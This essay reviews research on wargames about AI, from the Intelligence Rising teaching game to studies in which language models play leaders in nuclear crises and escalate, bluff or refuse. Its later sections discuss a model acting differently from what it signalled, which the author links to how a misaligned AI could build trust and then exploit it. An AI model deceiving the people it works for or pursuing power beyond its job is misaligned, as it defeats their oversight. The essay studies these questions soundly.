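That was a good or lucky guess by the designers. The players had no part in it, so it isn't evidence that playing the game produces forecasts. The game's main miss also came from the designers, so it isn't evidence about playing the game either. They gave the leading roles to giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft and treated start-ups as occasional shocks, but start-ups went on to build many of the best systems. Early experiments had suggested that extra teams rarely changed the outcome, but those teams had no power to regulate AI and, unlike OpenAI, no advanced AI research. According to Axios, teams can now play companies like OpenAI or DeepSeek.

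The experiments that Avin and colleagues cited in support of their method provide a better argument for forecasting. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compared ways of predicting the decisions made in six real conflicts, including a protest by Dutch artists, a pay dispute in American football and a nurses' strike. Participants read a description and chose the most likely decision from a short list. Some used only their own judgement. Others, mostly students, played the people involved and negotiated, usually for an hour or less, until they reached a decision or ran out of time. The role-players' decisions matched the real ones 64% of the time. Game theorists were right 37% of the time and people using unaided judgement 28%, while guessing would have been right 27% of the time.

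Some critics suspected that the choice of conflicts had put the game theorists at a disadvantage. In response, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) added three conflicts of the kinds that game theorists prefer, including a 1975 dispute between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates, and dropped one in which the parties didn't interact. Across the eight conflicts, role-play was right 62% of the time and game theorists 31%, no better than students using their own judgement. The most common role-play result was correct in seven of the eight.

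In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) compared imagining a role with acting it out. Among participants who only imagined the roles, naval postgraduate students were right 31% of the time and undergraduates 33%. Groups that acted the roles out were right 60% of the time.

These results should encourage anyone who runs Intelligence Rising, because the benefit came from interaction, and students achieved it without being union leaders or generals. However, *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) advises that players should be somewhat like the people they represent and that the role-play should match the real situation in key respects.

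The match to the situation is the problem. In Green's simulations, the players' decision was itself the forecast, so nobody had to rule on what it led to. In Intelligence Rising, a facilitator and a die roll determine what the players' decisions lead to. Green's participants also chose from a list that contained the right answer or something close to it, and for six of the eight conflicts the list was written after the conflict had ended. No one can write such a list for the arrival of radically transformative AI.

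Longer stories are also harder to get right. Green's role-players had to get only one decision right, but a story about an AI race depends on many. If each decision had a 62% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right in a series of five would be 0.62^5, or about 9%.

Green recounts a case that comes closer to forecasting something new. After New Zealand's government split up its electricity generator in 1999, managers at Contact Energy, a competitor, role-played the companies in the new market. The players behaved so differently from what the managers expected that the managers ignored the result. One manager later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one anecdote, and it involved a new market, not a new technology. But it suggests that role-play might help with narrow questions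 about AI, such as whether two governments will accept a particular inspection clause. Green called for more tests on unresolved conflicts. Researchers could fix the options in advance, run the same negotiation with many groups and wait to see what happens.

### What players learn

The game's defenders built Intelligence Rising mainly to teach, so they can defend it without showing that it forecasts well. The facilitators report that the game can greatly change players' beliefs, that many players become humbler about strategic plans, and that players notice how important cybersecurity and computing power are. Players who act as a company or a rival government also come to see why it might behave as it does.

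All this is plausible. A player who has watched a treaty collapse because a partner was secretly cheating will probably remember why verification matters. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that these are facilitators' impressions, formed during and right after the games, so they can't show what players still believed a month later.

The team has promised firmer evidence. The 2025 study mentions separate research using surveys and interviews. The *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge research centre where Avin worked on the game, describes surveys before and after play and says publications will follow "shortly". The team does not appear to have published the results yet.

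Even a large shift in those surveys would not by itself show that players had learned something, because their new beliefs might be no better founded than their old ones. CSER says the game's first aim is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to policy teams in government and companies. A vivid game can do that even if the scenario is unlikely. The facilitators warn players about the fast timeline in the debrief, but the briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, say players will see dynamics "representative of the future" of AI development.

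A participant who leaves a session convinced that American companies can't be nationalised, or that governments always lag, may have learned only a rule of the game. The facilitators face the same risk. They now advise governments to examine nationalisation early, based partly on games in which their own rulings made nationalisation easier for China.

The team could test whether players absorb the game's assumptions about timing by running it at two speeds. Half the groups would reach radically transformative AI in the fourth turn and half in the eighth, and a month later all players would say when they expect it in reality. If those who played the faster version expected it sooner, the game would be passing on its designers' assumptions. Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, should be able to afford a small trial like this, since its income was £306,497 in the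 year to April 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* entry.

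## Language models as players in crisis simulations

Wargames played by language models seem to solve two problems. Because the models make the players' decisions, nobody has to guess how an AI would decide, as a person playing one must. The games also take little time and effort to run. Facilitators ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising from 2020 to 2024, whereas the archive behind *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a simulated dispute over Greenland, holds 3,615 games and 108,450 decisions.

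Most of these simulations are about crises between states, often nuclear ones, not an AI takeover. Their best-known result is that the models escalate the conflict, sometimes as far as nuclear weapons, and researchers disagree about why.

### The escalation finding

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of one model govern eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Most of the five models they tested escalated even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases a country launched nuclear weapons. Newer models have since replaced all five. Rivera and colleagues also warned that the details of their prompts probably affected the results.

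*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate an accident.

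Panda and Reddie note that tactical nuclear weapons, meant for military targets in the disputed area, were used in 95% of the games. Some of this use may have resulted from accidents, which happened in 86% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when it was losing badly.

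Deadlines changed which models won. Against the other models, Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline. It also used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game, compared with 17% of open-ended games.

These numbers are so small that even if deadlines made no difference, a split as lopsided as GPT-5.2's would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and the same is true of Claude's. The two records also aren't independent, since half of each model's games were against the other. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the rest of the story. For example, a leader who must win by turn 20 may also have a regime that is about to fall. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations*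 (2026) pointed out that the scenarios were extreme, with regimes often facing a first strike or annihilation.

### The comparison with human experts

Payne's tournament had no human players, so it can't show whether people would have behaved differently. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with older models. They recruited 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, to advise a US president during a crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. In separate runs, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams of advisers, including their discussions. The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear.

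GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Where they differed, the models were sometimes less aggressive than the experts. All three chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon handle targeting.

Lamparth and colleagues then made the simulated advisers pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", but this produced no significant difference in what the teams chose. The simulated discussions stayed in what the researchers call a "farcical harmony", whereas a real pacifist on a crisis team would argue with the others. Current models may well hold a role better than these three did, but researchers would have to rerun the comparison to find out.

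### Three explanations

Payne looks for the cause in the models themselves and describes each as having something like a strategic personality, with Claude a "calculating hawk" and GPT-5.2 a Jekyll and Hyde. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to learn escalation but not surrender. The evidence that training matters is mixed. Panda and Reddie find it reasonable to suspect training on human feedback, in which people's ratings teach a model which answers to prefer. But according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the most escalatory model in Rivera and colleagues' study was the only one without that training.

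Panda and Reddie put more weight on the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and far fewer writers have explained how to end a limited nuclear war or live with a defeat. In public, governments also exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, while officials voice their doubts in private. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both 2024 studies, also suspects the training data. The Decoder, a technology news site, quoted Schneider as saying "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay", a reference to the famously aggressive American general.

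This is plausible but hard to test, since developers don't publish their training data. It also can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 played meekly in one scenario and ruthlessly in the next, though its training texts were the same in both.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect the game. The two analysts, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, and tried three set-ups with a few runs of each:

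- The players set their own agendas. They avoided war, though they did stage nuclear demonstrations.
- Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations.
- Red received an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms. The players used nuclear weapons.

League and Dawson's design differed from Payne's in at least two ways. In the first two set-ups the players had no assigned goals, and they wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. League and Dawson say they don't know which difference mattered.

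| | Players set their own goals | The game sets a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | League and Dawson, first two set-ups: no war | League and Dawson, third set-up: nuclear use |
| Menu of moves | Neither study tried this | Payne: tactical nuclear use in 95% of games |

League and Dawson mention no change to the free-form moves in their third set-up, so the objective is the likelier cause of the change within their own runs, but a few runs can't establish that. They propose keeping the model version and scenario fixed while varying the objective and whether moves are free-form, which they think would take a few hundred runs. Payne's transcripts show that assigned goals had some influence. Playing a rising power, Claude justified an attack by citing the scenario's instruction to "press my advantage decisively".

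Other studies suggest that instructions matter. When Lamparth and colleagues added the president's priorities to the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, even though one priority was to avoid escalating the crisis. The other two models held fire less often.

An instruction can also restrain a model. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior officers, after a Russian drilling platform appeared in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The prompt penalised escalation. The model banned oil exports, staged media footage and ran deniable undersea operations, but stayed below open conflict and made no nuclear threats. Experts on Russia found it too logical and measured for the Kremlin. Wolfe attributes this partly to the penalty and partly to training texts, which supposedly push models towards rational,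 consensus-style answers. Panda and Reddie blame training texts for the opposite fault, so the explanation can fit either result.

A model's disposition and the structure of the game can both affect how often it goes to war. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models went to war at very different rates in the baseline game. Adding more powers raised the rate for every model, by five percentage points for GPT-5 and by 30 for Claude Sonnet.

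### The same model, asked again

If a model is disposed to escalate, it should do so fairly consistently. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested this by asking eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They varied the country and the wording, shuffled the options and ran every prompt five times on each model, producing about 380,000 answers.

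All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, although some of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. Actual nuclear use stayed below 2% for every model. Jensen and colleagues conclude that a single run can't characterise a model, and Payne's 21 games were spread over seven scenarios, which allowed few repeats.

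The language of the prompt can also change a model's decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models decide whether to launch a nuclear strike on an opponent that couldn't retaliate. In the prompt, the leadership expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the sides were level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese.

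The language the model reasoned in mattered more than the language of the prompt. In the easily won scenario, the model launched in 37% of runs when told to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, and in 93% when told to reason in English. The same prompt with no instruction about reasoning language led to launches in only 40% of runs. Touchent thinks Japanese writing may link nuclear weapons more closely with their victims, which would support Panda and Reddie's point about training texts. But five of the nine models showed no language effect, and most of those five launched in almost every run.

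GPT-5.2 was tested in Touchent's study, in Payne's and in the benchmark. It chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions and in 93% to 100% of Touchent's runs. Both the benchmark and Touchent's study asked for a single decision, so the number of turns can't explain the gap. Touchent's prompt, however, told the model to win and removed any risk of retaliation. How escalatory GPT-5.2 is therefore depends on the game. The model still matters, because in Touchent's English runs with evenly matched sides, GPT-5.2 always launched and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

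### Why a thousand runs don't cure bias

Cheap repetition does help with unstable answers, since an average over many runs is steadier than one run. It doesn't help if the average is wrong. Suppose someone uses model-played games to estimate how often human leaders would use nuclear weapons in a certain crisis. The expected squared error of that estimate has two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance/*n*

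Here *n* is the number of independent runs. The variance measures how much runs differ from one another, and its contribution shrinks as *n* grows. The bias is the gap between the models' average behaviour and the leaders', and adding runs does not reduce it.

Suppose real leaders would use nuclear weapons 20% of the time, but simulated leaders do so 95% of the time. The simulation's estimate would be 75 percentage points too high, and more runs would mostly make it look more precise. Going from 21 runs to 1,000 would shrink the margin of error from about nine points to about 1.4, but the typical error, the square root of the formula above, would fall only from 75.2 points to 75.0.

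League and Dawson also argue that repeating a simulation won't reveal a systematic bias, just as weighing a steak a hundred times won't reveal the butcher's thumb on the scale. They recommend comparing different models, which can expose biases specific to one of them. But models trained on similar texts may share a bias, and averaging their results would preserve it.

Finding a bias that models share requires a standard outside the models, and no one has a record of leaders' decisions in a nuclear war between states. League and Dawson suggest comparing models with human players, with mathematically optimal play and with historical crises. Comparisons with history can mislead, because models may have memorised what happened. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

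### Whether these are wargames at all

Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games between models as wargaming. They see a wargame as a method for studying human judgement under pressure, so for them a contest between two models produces data about models but little evidence of how people would handle a nuclear crisis. Cohen (2026) goes further in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, arguing that even a model able to mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are.

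League and Dawson accept that games played only by models are mainly evidence about models, but reply that this is worth knowing. Future decisions may come from teams of people and AI systems, so they would widen the definition of a wargame to cover the thinking of any decision-maker, human or not. Panda and Reddie don't dismiss research on machine behaviour, so much of the dispute is about which studies should be called wargames.

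The reply is sound, but if AI advisers are the subject, a game should include the adviser as a government would install it, with its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that such a system may behave differently from the plain models they tested. The game should also include the people who receive the advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, whereas in Payne's tournament the models commanded the arsenals alone.

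Wolfe's game, in which people played one side, is already useful as an exercise. When the model invented a legal justification for the drilling platform, the attachés had to work out how to answer a baseless claim that sounded respectable. They later split over whether to keep pressing Russia or hold back. A model can give an alliance practice with that kind of disagreement even if it can't predict Moscow's behaviour.

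Panda and Reddie would rather have models support human games, for example by writing scenarios or helping the control team judge unusual moves. But *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes adjudicators as dominant players rather than impartial controllers, so a biased model in that role could determine the course of a game even if every player were human.

### Playing a president is not pursuing one's own goals

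The models in these crisis games pursue goals that the researchers wrote into the prompt, whereas a misaligned AI would have goals of its own. When Claude threatens nuclear war as the leader of a declining superpower, it is roughly following its instructions, so its ruthlessness is no evidence that it has goals of its own. The same problem would arise if the model were cast as an AI. GPT-4 played a rogue AI in Griffin and Riggs's game because the organisers gave it that role.

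The games are better evidence of ability. In Payne's tournament, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, it went further than it had signalled 70% of the time. A misaligned AI could use this skill of building trust and then exploiting it. But players chose a signal and an action separately, and the rules allowed them to differ, so Claude was making a legal bluff, as in poker, and its victims were other models. The results don't show whether Claude would deceive the people it works for. A better test would give a model an ordinary job, without an enemy or a character to play, and an opportunity to gain power that the job doesn't require.

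Models may also behave differently depending on how a scenario is framed. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. If a model launches in the game but refuses outside it, its choice in the game is weak evidence of how it would act if it thought the weapons were real.

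### Stress tests instead of policy evidence

Matlin and Riedl (2026) argue in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a documented argument, open to inspection, that the system is safe for that use. Matlin and Riedl worry most that when models both play and adjudicate, the same kind of system decides what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulation.

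They name five failure modes, and the earlier studies offer likely examples of most of them. Lamparth and colleagues' pacifists, who decided like everyone else, look like "role collapse". France's unavoidable march on Russia looks like a "failure of strategic imagination". Rivera and colleagues used a separate model, GPT-3.5, to summarise the consequences of each day's actions, which risks both "adjudication opacity", where nobody can tell why an action had the result it did, and "escalation-through-adjudication", where the rulings themselves escalate the conflict. The fifth, "decision laundering", is a danger for the institution that commissions the game, since a doubtful choice can gain authority from having been simulated.

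Matlin and Riedl would use open-ended wargames to stress-test models that might influence real decisions. Stress-testing requires much less of a game than forecasting does, because one clear failure is worth investigating even if nobody knows how often it would occur. Passing such a test means little, because a model may behave differently under other conditions. Someone who had watched only GPT-5.2's open-ended games might have judged it cautious, but its games with deadlines gave a reason to test it under time pressure before any ministry relied on its advice.
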